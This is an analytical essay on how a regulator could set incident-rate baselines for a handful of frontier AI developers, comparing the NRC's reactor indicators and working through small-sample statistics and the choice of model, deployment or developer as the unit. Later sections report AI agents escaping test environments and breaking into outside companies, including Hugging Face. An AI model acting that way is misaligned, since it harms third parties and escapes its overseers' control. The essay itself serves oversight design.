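# Setting indicator baselines for frontier AI with few developers and fast model turnover

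## How reactor oversight sets its norms and how frontier AI differs

In safety regulation, an indicator is a number that a plant or company reports regularly to show how safely it is performing. To tell whether four emergency shutdowns in a year is a poor record or an ordinary one, a regulator needs a baseline, the record or value that represents normal performance and against which it judges new values. It also needs a threshold, the indicator value at which it changes its response. Finally, it must know the exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, because four shutdowns in 8,000 hours of operation is a better result than four in 2,000.

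A regulator of frontier AI would have to settle all of this with little past data. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. One plausible indicator for them is the number of unauthorised actions their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) take in a given number of hours. There is no long history of such counts from which to work out a normal value.

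Unlike frontier AI, US nuclear power had a fleet-wide record to draw on when it set its norms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, has judged them against indicator thresholds since 2000, and it derived the lowest of those thresholds from that record. NRC staff papers give the derivation almost number by number, which shows what the method needed to work.

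### The Reactor Oversight Process

According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024), the agency's Reactor Oversight Process took effect at all operating plants on 2 April 2000 and replaced a system in which NRC staff graded each plant every 12 to 24 months. Congress, the industry and the public had complained that the agency's decisions were hard to predict and too subjective, and that its regional offices gave similar problems different weight. To address these complaints, the new process included indicators with fixed thresholds.

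The NRC's *Performance Indicators* page lists 17 indicators. Plant operators submit the data every quarter, and NRC inspectors check it. The indicators belong to seven areas that the NRC calls cornerstones, including events that could start an accident, the systems that would contain one, and emergency preparedness. The commissioners voted for a leaner version of the reactor oversight process in March 2026, but Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the seven cornerstones remain.

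Each indicator value falls into one of up to four colour bands, which the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) defines by how far performance has moved from the usual:

- Green: within the normal range of the industry's history.
- White: outside that range, with a minimal reduction in safety margin.
- Yellow: still acceptable, with a significant reduction in margin.
- Red: an unacceptable loss of margin, although some would remain before the public faced undue risk.

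The colours determine how much attention a plant receives. Every plant gets a minimum programme of inspections, which the NRC calls "baseline" inspection (a different sense of the word from the one above). The agency cut the hours of that programme by 38 percent through the 2026 vote and related changes, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A plant that leaves Green gets more inspection. The NRC sorts plants into five columns, from "Licensee Response", where the operating company handles its own problems, to "Unacceptable Performance" (*Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, 2026). Inspectors' findings also carry colours, and *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)* (Travers, 1999) specified that crossing an inspection threshold should mean the same as crossing an indicator threshold. For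 performance in 2025, the NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in the best column and the other five in the second.

### Unplanned shutdowns: from the fleet's record to a threshold

A scram is a rapid shutdown of the nuclear reaction, whether automatic or started by an operator. The NRC counts the unplanned ones and divides by exposure, which here is the number of hours the reactor was critical, that is, sustaining a chain reaction:

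value = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (critical hours in the last four quarters)

The factor of 7,000 hours represents a year of operation at 80 percent of capacity. A plant with three scrams in 8,000 critical hours therefore scores 2.6, and a fourth scram would raise the score to 3.5. With only 5,000 critical hours, three scrams would score 4.2. The indicator turns White above 3, Yellow above 6 and Red above 25. *Reactor Oversight Process* (Lochbaum, 2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes how Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey went White on its fourth scram in the second quarter of 2016.

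The figure of 3 came from the plants' own data. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, supplied a histogram for each indicator showing the highest value that each plant had recorded. Travers (1999) explained to the commissioners in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* that staff then chose a value, to at most two significant figures, that left about 95 percent of the plants in Green. Staff deliberately used the worst values because scrams are partly a matter of luck. A sound plant will have a bad year now and then, and a threshold based on typical years would have flagged it.

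The scram threshold was easy to set from the histogram, because the vast majority of plants had stayed below three scrams a year for the previous three years. A separate NRC study, covering 1987 to 1995, found an average of 2.1 per reactor-year. Staff also checked the threshold of three against the plants' existing risk studies, which had assumed an average of 7.4 scrams a year, so a plant at three raised no concern about risk.

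Staff decided against setting the threshold at the mean of the plants' values plus two standard deviations, because that sum depends on how bad the bad plants are, while the percentile depends only on how many there are. Suppose an invented fleet of 20 plants has worst annual scram counts of 1 at six plants, 2 at seven, 3 at six and 4 at the last one. The mean is 2.1, and the mean plus two standard deviations is about 3.9. If the last plant deteriorates from 4 scrams to 12, the mean increases only to 2.5, but the standard deviation more than doubles and the threshold rises to about 7, so a plant with six scrams would pass as normal. The 95 percent rule gives 3 in both cases, since 19 of the 20 plants are at or below it.

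The NRC did not always follow its own preference. One indicator, unplanned power changes, counts sudden swings of more than 20 percent in a reactor's output. For this indicator, the NRC used the industry mean plus one standard deviation, based on data from July 1995 to June 1997, which came to 6 per 7,000 hours.

### Tying the upper thresholds to risk

A percentile threshold singles out the worst 5% of a fleet however safe the fleet is, and some of the NRC's advisers disputed the rule. For the two higher thresholds, staff used probabilistic risk assessments, which model the chains of failure that could damage a plant's reactor core and estimate how often to expect them. Their main output is the core damage frequency, measured in events per reactor-year.

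The NRC had no numerical definition of unacceptable risk, but under its guidance on changes to a plant's licence, an increase in core damage frequency of more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year was not acceptable. Staff used that figure for the White/Yellow threshold, reasoning that uncorrected poor operating practice would amount to a permanent change in the plant. For the Yellow/Red threshold, they used an increase ten times as large, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

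The NRC then raised the frequency of scrams in each risk model until the core damage frequency had risen by the chosen amount, and recorded the number of scrams at that point. It ran 13 models, seven of them its own simplified models and six from plant operators, and the trade association sent results from 12 more. In its own runs, the NRC left rare and dangerous events, such as pipe breaks and the loss of outside power, at their normal frequency. Any such event would bring inspectors to the plant anyway, and scaling it up along with ordinary shutdowns would have distorted the result.

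The number of scrams a year needed to reach the first risk limit varied considerably between plants. Travers reports about 5 at Palo Verde, 6.4 at San Onofre, 7.3 in one model of Brunswick, 9 at Perry and more than 10 in several models. The industry's results included the lowest figure, 4.5, and one of 34. Staff settled on 6, giving less weight to the 4.5 because that study had scaled up every kind of scram, including those from loss of outside power.

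In nearly every model that produced a figure, reaching the second limit took 35 or more scrams a year, and in some it took over 100. Staff called the threshold "realistically unachievable" and set it at 25, which would mean an unplanned shutdown about every two weeks. Of the indicator's three numbers, one therefore reflects the fleet's usual performance, one reflects risk, which varies widely between plants, and the last has little practical use.

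Staff also required the step from normal to risky to be larger than the swings that chance alone produces, because otherwise the regulator cannot tell deterioration from bad luck. This condition applies to any indicator of this kind. Large changes in the availability of certain cooling systems hardly altered the modelled risk, so for these indicators staff relied on existing operating limits or their own judgement. Unplanned power changes and failures of safety systems have no Yellow or Red band, because the NRC could not connect them directly with risk data.

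### The check against plants already rated

After setting the thresholds, staff checked whether those thresholds would have identified the plants that the NRC already considered poor. They took 17 reactors that senior managers had rated superior, average, in decline ("trending"), or bad enough for the agency's watch list, and looked up each reactor's worst values, using data from 1993 onwards for most indicators. The table shows how many reactors exceeded the White threshold on each of two indicators. A safety system failure here means a condition that could have prevented a safety system from performing its function.

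| Earlier NRC rating | Reactors | More than 3 scrams in a year | More than 5 safety system failures in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trending | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Watch list | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The scram indicator alone would have missed five of the six watch-list reactors. Safety system failures clearly separated the best reactors from the worst, but they also put two average reactors, Point Beach 1 and 2, in the same band as the worst. Those two also had the only Yellow values in the exercise, for the unavailability of their emergency power supply. The NRC concluded that the indicators could generally distinguish poor plants from superior ones but were less effective in the middle of the range.

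The result deserves some caution because the check relied on the older rating system, which the NRC was about to abandon for its subjectivity. Travers acknowledges that the check is valid only if senior managers had identified the right plants at the right time. Some of the poor ratings also rested on design faults, which no indicator measured and which staff expected inspectors to find.

Even so, the exercise led staff to change the programme's indicators. They pooled their 17 reactors with 16 that the trade association had analysed. They dropped one proposed indicator, the number of times safety systems had actuated, because it put only one of the 33 reactors in White and gave no information that the other indicators lacked. They added safety system failures, which had matched the earlier ratings best.

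The larger pool also let them see how changing the threshold by one scram would affect the number of plants that exceeded it. Nine of the 33 plants exceeded the threshold of 3 scrams at some point. A threshold of 2 would have caught 13, and a threshold of 4 only five. A regulator needs dozens of plants to check in this way whether a threshold is too sensitive.

### What the method took for granted

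The most basic requirement was a large number of units. "About 95 percent of plants" means something when there are a hundred or so plants, because five can be outliers and the rest still form a recognisable norm.

Common thresholds also required the plants to be similar. All the plants shared one scram threshold, although the same number of scrams did not mean the same risk at each. Some plants differed too much for a common threshold to work. Palo Verde lacks one of the usual means of removing heat from the core after a shutdown, and staff said it would need separate, lower limits for some indicators. For emergency diesel generators, they proposed one limit for plants with two and a looser one for plants with more. A new design such as the AP1000 starts without any such record.

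Reactor oversight also had several years of comparable data. Some of the industry's figures went back to 1990, but plants had improved so much by 1993 that the earlier figures dominated the later ones. Staff left the first three years out of the check, which they could do because they had five more.

Indicator definitions had to stay stable, though the NRC did change a few. One indicator, which counted scrams involving loss of normal cooling, had caused continual questions about what to count. The NRC replaced it in 2007 and shortened the window from three years to one. For ordinary scrams, some in the industry feared that counting manual shutdowns would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor, and the NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months. The replacement would probably have missed some scrams, so the NRC kept the old definition, which also kept the historical record unbroken.

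Exposure was the easiest condition to meet. Operators know how many hours a reactor has been critical, and those hours are largely comparable across plants. The upper thresholds also required an accepted model for converting a change in the indicator into a change in risk.

### How far frontier AI meets those conditions

The plainest difference is the number of units, with an estimated five to ten frontier AI companies against 95 reactors. State legislation such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 defines the companies it covers. Under SB 53, enacted in September 2025, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The count is an estimate because the law does not list the companies and they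 seldom publish how much computation a model took. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the most likely to qualify. One or two other large technology companies might also qualify, depending on the size of the models they train themselves.

The products change quickly too. In 2025 Anthropic released seven models on six dates, at intervals of 16 to 87 days: Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, Haiku 4.5 on 15 October and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The NRC's scram indicator covers four quarters of the same reactor, but a four-quarter indicator for Anthropic at the end of 2025 would have mixed the behaviour of all seven models with that of older ones still in use.

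The industry's leading model changes even more often. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. In 2026 it counted 17 changes at the top of the index from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. At that rate, the most capable model would typically change about twice between quarterly reports.

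Tenure at the top is a poor guide to how long a model stays in use, however. A model that has lost the lead may go on serving customers for a year or more, and its record of incidents goes on growing. The developers' retirement notices give a better idea of service life:

| Model | Released | Withdrawn from the developer's programming interface | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
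| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-4.5 preview (OpenAI) | February 2025 | July 2025 | between 4 and 5 months |

Three models are too few for an average, and OpenAI had labelled the shortest-lived one a preview. Their service lives vary by a factor of about five, and even the longest is shorter than the three years of scram data behind the NRC's threshold. Model generations also overlap. Customers could use Claude 3 Opus throughout 2025 while Anthropic released seven newer models, so a developer's total for any quarter depends partly on how its customers divide their work between old and new models.

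Measuring exposure requires a well-defined unit as well as good records. The nearest equivalent of a reactor's critical hour is the agent-hour, one hour of operation by one AI agent, which a developer could log. But a reactor at full power does much the same thing every hour, whereas an agent running on a new model may work on longer tasks, with wider access to other systems, than its predecessor did. Two quarters with the same number of agent-hours could therefore differ greatly in how often something could go wrong.

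## What five developers can and cannot establish as normal

The NRC derived its lowest thresholds by peer comparison, judging each plant by the performance of the others. In an invented example of the same method, AI developers A, B, C, D and E each log one million agent-hours in a quarter and report 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 confirmed unauthorised actions by their agents, respectively. The counts are directly comparable because the developers have equal exposure.

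E's count looks abnormal. A useful rule would flag E from these five numbers and would not flag a developer whose count was high only by chance.

### Percentiles

The NRC's usual rule left about 95 percent of plants below the threshold. Each of five developers makes up 20 percent of the group, so the share below a threshold can be 80 or 100 percent, but not 95. A spreadsheet can calculate a 95th percentile by interpolating between the two highest counts. With counts of 4 and 13, the usual method gives 11.2, four-fifths of the way between them. Unless the top two counts tie, this limit is always below the highest count, so it flags one developer every quarter, however well all five perform.

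The regulator could instead set its limit at the highest of the five values. It wants the limit to match the true 95th percentile, the value that 95 percent of comparable developers would stay below if there were many of them. If the five are independent draws from that larger group, each has a 0.95 chance of falling below the true percentile, so the chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. The highest value therefore has only about a 23 percent chance of exceeding the true percentile, and the rest of the time the limit would be too strict.

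The probability that the highest of n values lies above the 95th percentile is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. It is 40 percent for ten developers and 99 percent for ninety plants, and at least 59 values are needed to reach 95 percent. With five developers, the regulator can be 95 percent confident only that the highest value lies above the 55th percentile, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

This is Wilks's formula, which reactor engineers use to show that a reactor would survive a burst coolant pipe. They simulate the accident many times with randomly varied inputs. After 59 runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the highest fuel temperature in those runs exceeds the true 95th percentile. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes the method as common in the nuclear industry. In its *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P,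 Revision 0* (2004), the NRC accepted a version from the reactor maker Westinghouse that needs 124 runs because it covers three outputs, the peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding and two measures of the cladding's oxidation. Engineers can run more simulations when they need more results, but a regulator with five frontier developers cannot obtain another 54.

Even 59 results give a cautious limit rather than an accurate one. In one test by Hallee and Metzroth, the true 95th percentile was 1.645 and the formula gave 2.313, about 41 percent too high.

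The highest value can also vary widely between samples. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, drew one sample of 58 values from a known distribution, then 1,000 more samples from the same distribution. The highest values in those samples ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, although the distribution's 95th percentile was 27.7. They also proved that a repeat sample has a 50 percent chance of exceeding the original's highest value, even when the distribution hasn't changed. With four repeats, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 80 percent.

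If six values come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so a new value has a one in six chance of exceeding the highest of five earlier ones. A regulator that used last quarter's highest count as this quarter's limit would on average flag each developer in about 17 percent of quarters, even if none had changed. With ninety plants, this false-alarm rate would be 1 in 91.

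Pál and Makai recommend a different test, which sets the limit independently of the data and counts how many results stay below it. To show with 95 percent confidence that 95 percent of outcomes are acceptable, 99 of 100 runs must stay below the limit. Five developers cannot provide that assurance either. If all five stayed below the limit, the regulator could be 95 percent confident only that at least 55 percent of comparable developers would do so.

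Counting each developer's quarters separately does not solve the shortage of data. It gives 60 values from five developers over three years, but Wilks's formula requires independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Successive quarters from one developer resemble each other, and the developer will have replaced its leading models several times over the three years.

### Standard deviations

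Another common rule flags any value more than two standard deviations above the mean. In the example, the mean is 5 and the sample standard deviation is about 4.53, so the limit is about 14.1. E's value of 13 is below that limit and is not flagged.

Now suppose E reports 130 unauthorised actions instead. The mean rises to 28.4 and the standard deviation to 56.8, so the limit becomes about 142 and E passes again. No count would be high enough to exceed the limit, because any increase in E's count raises the limit by more.

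The proof takes a few lines. Let d be the distance of the highest value above the mean. Differences from the mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 differences must add up to −d. Their squares are smallest when they are all equal, at −d/(n − 1) each, and then add up to d²/(n − 1). The sum of all the squares is therefore at least d² + d²/(n − 1), which equals d²n/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 gives the smallest possible variance, and comparing d with its square root shows that

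d ≤ (n − 1)/√n × the sample standard deviation

With five values, none can be more than 4/√5, or 1.79, standard deviations from the mean, so a two-standard-deviation rule can never flag any of them. That rule needs at least six developers before it can flag one, and a three-standard-deviation rule needs at least eleven. Shiffler likewise concluded that small data sets cannot contain values more than four standard deviations from the mean, a threshold some rules use to define outliers.

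Using the population formula, which divides by n instead of n − 1, does not help. Samuelson (1968) proved in *How Deviant Can You Be?* that, with that formula, no member of a group of n can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. For five developers that maximum is exactly 2, so none can exceed a limit set at 2 standard deviations. In the example the limit becomes 13.1, just above E's 13.

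A one-standard-deviation rule, like the one the NRC used for unplanned power changes, would set the limit at 9.5 and flag E. But it would also flag far too many other values. Even if all five developers' values came from the same normal distribution, the rule would flag an average of 0.8 developers per quarter.

The regulator could also leave out the developer it is examining. The other four have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the two-standard-deviation limit falls to 4.6 and E is far above it. But four values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Under the same normal assumption, applying this rule to every developer in turn would flag each one by chance in about 9 percent of quarters, instead of the 2 percent expected from a two-standard-deviation limit.

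Outlier tests adjust for this by changing the critical value with the sample size. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the formula for one such test. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the critical value for a sample of five is about 1.72 standard deviations. E lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so this test flags it.

The same test would flag a developer for one extra event. If the five counts were 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the last would be 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, a more extreme outlier than E. This happens because the test measures distance only against the spread of the other values, and four identical counts have no spread. A test designed for event counts would show that a difference of one event is well within chance.

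### How uncertain the spread is

All these rules depend on the between-firm standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from five values. If the values are normally distributed, four times the sample variance divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution and lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95 percent of samples. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation therefore runs from √(4/11.14) to √(4/0.484) times the estimate, or from about 0.6 to 2.9 times.

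In the example, the interval for the estimated standard deviation of 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 13. With a mean of 5, a limit set two standard deviations above the mean could therefore fall anywhere between 10.4 and 31. E is clearly abnormal under the lowest limit, but a developer with 30 unauthorised actions would pass under the highest. The interval is probably too narrow for this example, because four counts close together and one far away do not look like a normal distribution.

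Larger groups improve each of the three results:

| Number of developers or plants | Chance that the highest value exceeds the true 95th percentile | Furthest possible value from the mean, in sample standard deviations | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1.79 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.85 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 59 | 95% | 7.55 | 0.85 to 1.22 |
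| 90 | 99% | 9.38 | 0.87 to 1.17 |

The observed spread also includes both lasting differences between developers and chance variation within a single quarter. When events happen independently at a steady rate, the variance of a count equals its expected value, which is about 5 here. Subtracting 5 from the observed variance of 20.5 leaves 15.5, so the lasting differences have a standard deviation of about 3.9.

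That estimate depends entirely on E. The other four counts have a variance of 0.7, less than the 3 expected from chance alone, so without E there would be no sign of a lasting difference between developers.

### Partial pooling

Statisticians have a standard method for comparing groups that each have little data. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate from its own result toward the average of all the groups, and moves it further when the group's own result is less reliable. In its simplest form,

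estimate = w × the developer's own count + (1 − w) × the group mean

where w = (variance between developers) ÷ (variance between developers + variance due to chance).

If developers hardly differ, w is close to 0 and a high count mostly reflects bad luck. If they differ greatly, w is close to 1 and the count largely stands. With a group mean of 5 and a chance variance of 5, the assumed differences between developers have a large effect on the result:

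| Assumed standard deviation between developers | Weight on the developer's own count (w) | Estimate for A (reported 2) | Estimate for E (reported 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 2.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.1 | 12.6 |

A Bayesian analysis estimates the standard deviation between developers rather than fixing it in advance. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution for how much developers are likely to differ, and updates it with the data. The data soon outweigh the prior when there are many developers, but five provide little information about how much developers differ, so the estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

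In the example, the estimate for E depends heavily on the prior for the standard deviation. A flat prior, which treats every standard deviation as equally plausible, gives 11.4. A prior under which the standard deviation is probably below 1 and very probably below 2 (half of a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1) gives 7.3. If ninety developers had the same mean and observed spread, the two priors would give about 11.1 and 10.7 for a developer that reported 13.

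Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, found the same problem in real data on how coaching affected scores on a US university admissions test at eight schools. A flat prior worked reasonably well, but one popular "noninformative" prior put most of its weight on a between-school standard deviation of 0.5 to 5 points, and the result closely matched that prior. When Gelman kept only three of the schools, the flat prior also failed because it allowed implausibly large differences between schools. He replaced it with a prior that made very large differences unlikely.

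Five developers are at the edge of what Gelman considered workable. He recommends starting with a flat prior unless there are fewer than about five groups, but he worries that with four or five groups it will overestimate the differences between them. The estimates would then move too little toward the mean, so E would look worse than it should.

Statisticians have not agreed on a replacement. Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue for using as a default the half-Cauchy, which favours small differences but still allows large ones. Gelman (2018) writes in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* that he has moved from earlier choices, including the half-Cauchy, to half of a normal distribution. A simulation study, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), compared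 two families of prior. In most settings, one gave less biased estimates of the between-group standard deviation, while the other generally gave shorter intervals that were about as reliable.

Partial pooling can still keep a regulator from overreacting to one bad quarter, if the regulator publishes its prior and shows the results under alternative priors. If developer E's classification changes with the prior, it depends on the regulator's judgement about how much developers differ, and the regulator should defend that judgement openly.

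### Shared causes

The calculations so far treat the five developers as independent, which they are not. They hire from the same small pool of researchers, use similar training methods and buy services from the same contractors. A mistake at one contractor can therefore produce events at several developers in the same period.

In 2026, models from Meta and Google reached the systems of outside companies during cybersecurity tests run by the same firm, Irregular. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had inadvertently given Meta's model internet access. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular attributed the problem to human error in setting up its tests and said it had since fixed the known issues. OpenAI and Anthropic also named Irregular in their accounts of incidents, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*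 (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

A count by developer would treat these events as separate failures at separate companies. They are some evidence about each company, since each chose the contractor and each model behaved in its own way once it had internet access. But they are poor evidence of how often such events would arise independently.

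Correlation between developers reduces the information in the group. If every pair of n developers has a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent developers. With a correlation of 0.5, five developers are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding more developers with the same correlation would barely help, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 2.

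A shared cause can also hide deterioration by moving the norm. Suppose a contractor's error adds three events each at A, B, C and D, making the counts 5, 6, 6, 7 and 13. The group mean rises from 5 to 7.4. E previously reported more than four times the average of the others and now reports about twice as much, although nothing has changed at E. If the error had also added three events at E, every developer would have stayed the same distance from the mean, and a peer comparison based on that distance would have shown no change.

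Nuclear reactors also share suppliers and designs, but a nuclear regulator with ninety plants can compare those that use a supplier with those that do not. When four of five AI developers use the same contractor, only one is left for comparison. An AI regulator can at least record the cause of each event alongside the developer's name, then recalculate the group's figures with each shared cause counted once.

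### Five developers as the whole population

The best defence of peer norms is that the five developers may be the whole population rather than a sample. If only five companies train frontier models, the regulator has data on all of them and does not have to estimate the 95th percentile of a larger group. Wilks's formula and the interval for the standard deviation both deal with uncertainty about a larger group, so on this view the regulator does not need them.

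This is right for describing the quarter. E reported 13 of the 25 confirmed unauthorised actions with a fifth of the agent-hours. The mean was exactly 5 and the population standard deviation was 4.05; neither figure has sampling error. Gelman likewise distinguishes the standard deviation of the groups actually observed from that of a larger population they might have come from, and finds that analysts can estimate the first more precisely, especially when there are few groups. A regulator needs only the description to know where last quarter's events occurred or to decide which company to visit first.

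A baseline has to do more than describe last quarter's counts, because the regulator will use it to judge future counts. Even if the same five companies report next quarter, their counts will differ from last quarter's partly by chance. Company E's count of 13 could have been 10 or 16 with the same models, staff and safeguards. Having every company's count from last quarter does not remove that variation.

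The NRC also had records for nearly every operating plant, and it still allowed for chance when it set its lowest thresholds. It could judge how much to allow because it had several years of data from about a hundred plants. One quarter's counts from five developers cannot show how much any developer's count normally varies over time.

The five counts cover every developer in the quarter just ended, but predicting the next quarter's counts from them requires an assumption about how similar the two quarters will be. Some of the agents that produce the next counts will run on models that were not in use before, and a sixth company may have joined the group.

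## Choosing what to count and detecting a change within weeks

Five developers are too few to establish a norm, but a regulator can still watch each of them for change. It needs a record that continues from one quarter to the next, so it has to decide whether to keep one for each model, each developer, or each deployment. A deployment is one use of a model with a particular set of tools and permissions, such as an agent that writes code for customers.

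### The model, the deployment or the developer

The argument for tracking developers instead of models comes from a debate about whom AI laws should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law should cover companies that spend heavily on AI research (for example, $1 billion a year) instead of models above a certain size. The companies at the frontier change far more slowly than their models, so a rule written for companies would need fewer updates. For the same reason, an indicator measured for each company can build up a history. Anthropic released seven models in 2025, and a single company record could cover all of them.

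Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a law could define what counts as a new model. Developers often make one by training an old model further, combining several, or changing the software that connects a model to its tools. Records would stay short if every small adjustment started a new one. Limiting new records to major changes would require the regulator to specify in advance which technical changes matter, and which ones matter keeps changing. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also raises the possibility that models will learn continuously, which would leave no separate versions to keep records for. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose a regular report on everything the developer is training, storing or running, with an extra notice when it makes a major decision between reports.

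Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any single model. A developer may guard its research secrets badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly drop an internal safety check. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, but once a drug has left the factory, its maker seldom does anything that makes it riskier. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because a widely used system needs continuous monitoring.

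METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has already tried company-by-company assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release dates.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, although they expect the law's existing tests of common control to deal with this. They have no good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies. They also accept that rules for a developer will often concern its models, so a regulator could adopt their approach and still require figures for each model.

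Separate counts for each model matter because risk can change sharply with one release, and the change is slow to show in a developer's total. Suppose a developer averages 3 unauthorised actions per million agent-hours, then moves 5 percent of its hours to a new model that takes them at ten times the old rate. In a quarter of one million agent-hours, the expected total rises only from 3 to 4.35. Even without the new model, chance would produce 4 or more events in about 35 percent of quarters. If the new model's events were recorded separately, two would be enough to raise suspicion, because at the old rate its 50,000 agent-hours would produce two or more only 1 percent of the time.

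OpenAI had a real case of this kind in July 2026, when its agents escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release took part, and the research model drove most of the activity. A company total would combine the two models, while a record limited to released models would omit the research model.

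Deployment records cover that gap, because they can start when a developer's own staff begin using a model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

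The way people use a model can also change when the model does not. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before handing control back to the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product contributed to it along with the models' abilities. A record that tracked only the models would have missed part of the reason for any resulting change in risk.

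Each unit suits a different kind of indicator:

| Unit | Example of an indicator | What the record keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Share of runs of a fixed test in which the model exceeds its permissions | A sharp change with one release | Continuity after the model's withdrawal, and failures elsewhere in the company |
| Deployment | Unauthorised actions per million agent-hours of coding for customers | The effect of tools, permissions and users | Continuity when the product changes, and risks that pass from one use to another |
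| Developer | Time from detecting an incident to containing it | A history that outlasts models, and the quality of the company's response | Which model or use caused a change |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends that lawmakers choose measures that fit their purpose when deciding which companies or models to cover. It suggests using test results on finding software vulnerabilities to identify models that could help with cyberattacks, and the number of commercial users to identify models that much of the economy depends on.

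Even a developer-level indicator as simple as time to containment needs careful definition. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company took its first containment measures one day later. But a monitoring tool had already detected suspicious activity in the same research environment on 27 June. Staff decided then that the test could continue, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Counting from 27 June gives 23 days. The one-day figure also excludes the eight days between the first break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July and the 19 July alert. A developer that notices attacks late can still score well on containment, so the regulator should also ask how long each incident went unnoticed.

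A regulator can have all three kinds of record if developers label every event and every agent-hour with the model and the deployment. The developer's total is the best figure for triggering a response because it has the longest history, and the labels help explain a change in it. Suppose developer E ran a new model for 200,000 of its one million agent-hours, and 9 of its 13 unauthorised actions came from that model. The new model's rate would be 45 per million agent-hours, against 5 for the older models, so the regulator would know to ask about the new model first.

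Judging each category of event separately slows the detection of a change, although labeling events by category does not. If 3 events a quarter are split equally among three models, each model averages only one, and a change in such a small count takes much longer to detect. Pooling related measures speeds detection, as when the NRC combined three measures of emergency drills into one indicator.

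### Measuring exposure inside a developer

The precision of a rate depends on the number of events and the amount of exposure, and one company can supply a great deal of both. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the tests OpenAI started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. Later that month, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs (a run is one attempt by an agent at a task) for similar break-ins.

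Agent-hours are easy to log, but they depend on how fast the model works. If a new model does in half an hour what its predecessor did in an hour, the developer's agent-hours fall by half and its rate of unauthorised actions per agent-hour doubles, even though its agents did the same things. Agent-hours are also ambiguous when agents delegate. If an agent passes work to ten helpers that run in parallel for an hour, the developer could log one agent-hour or eleven.

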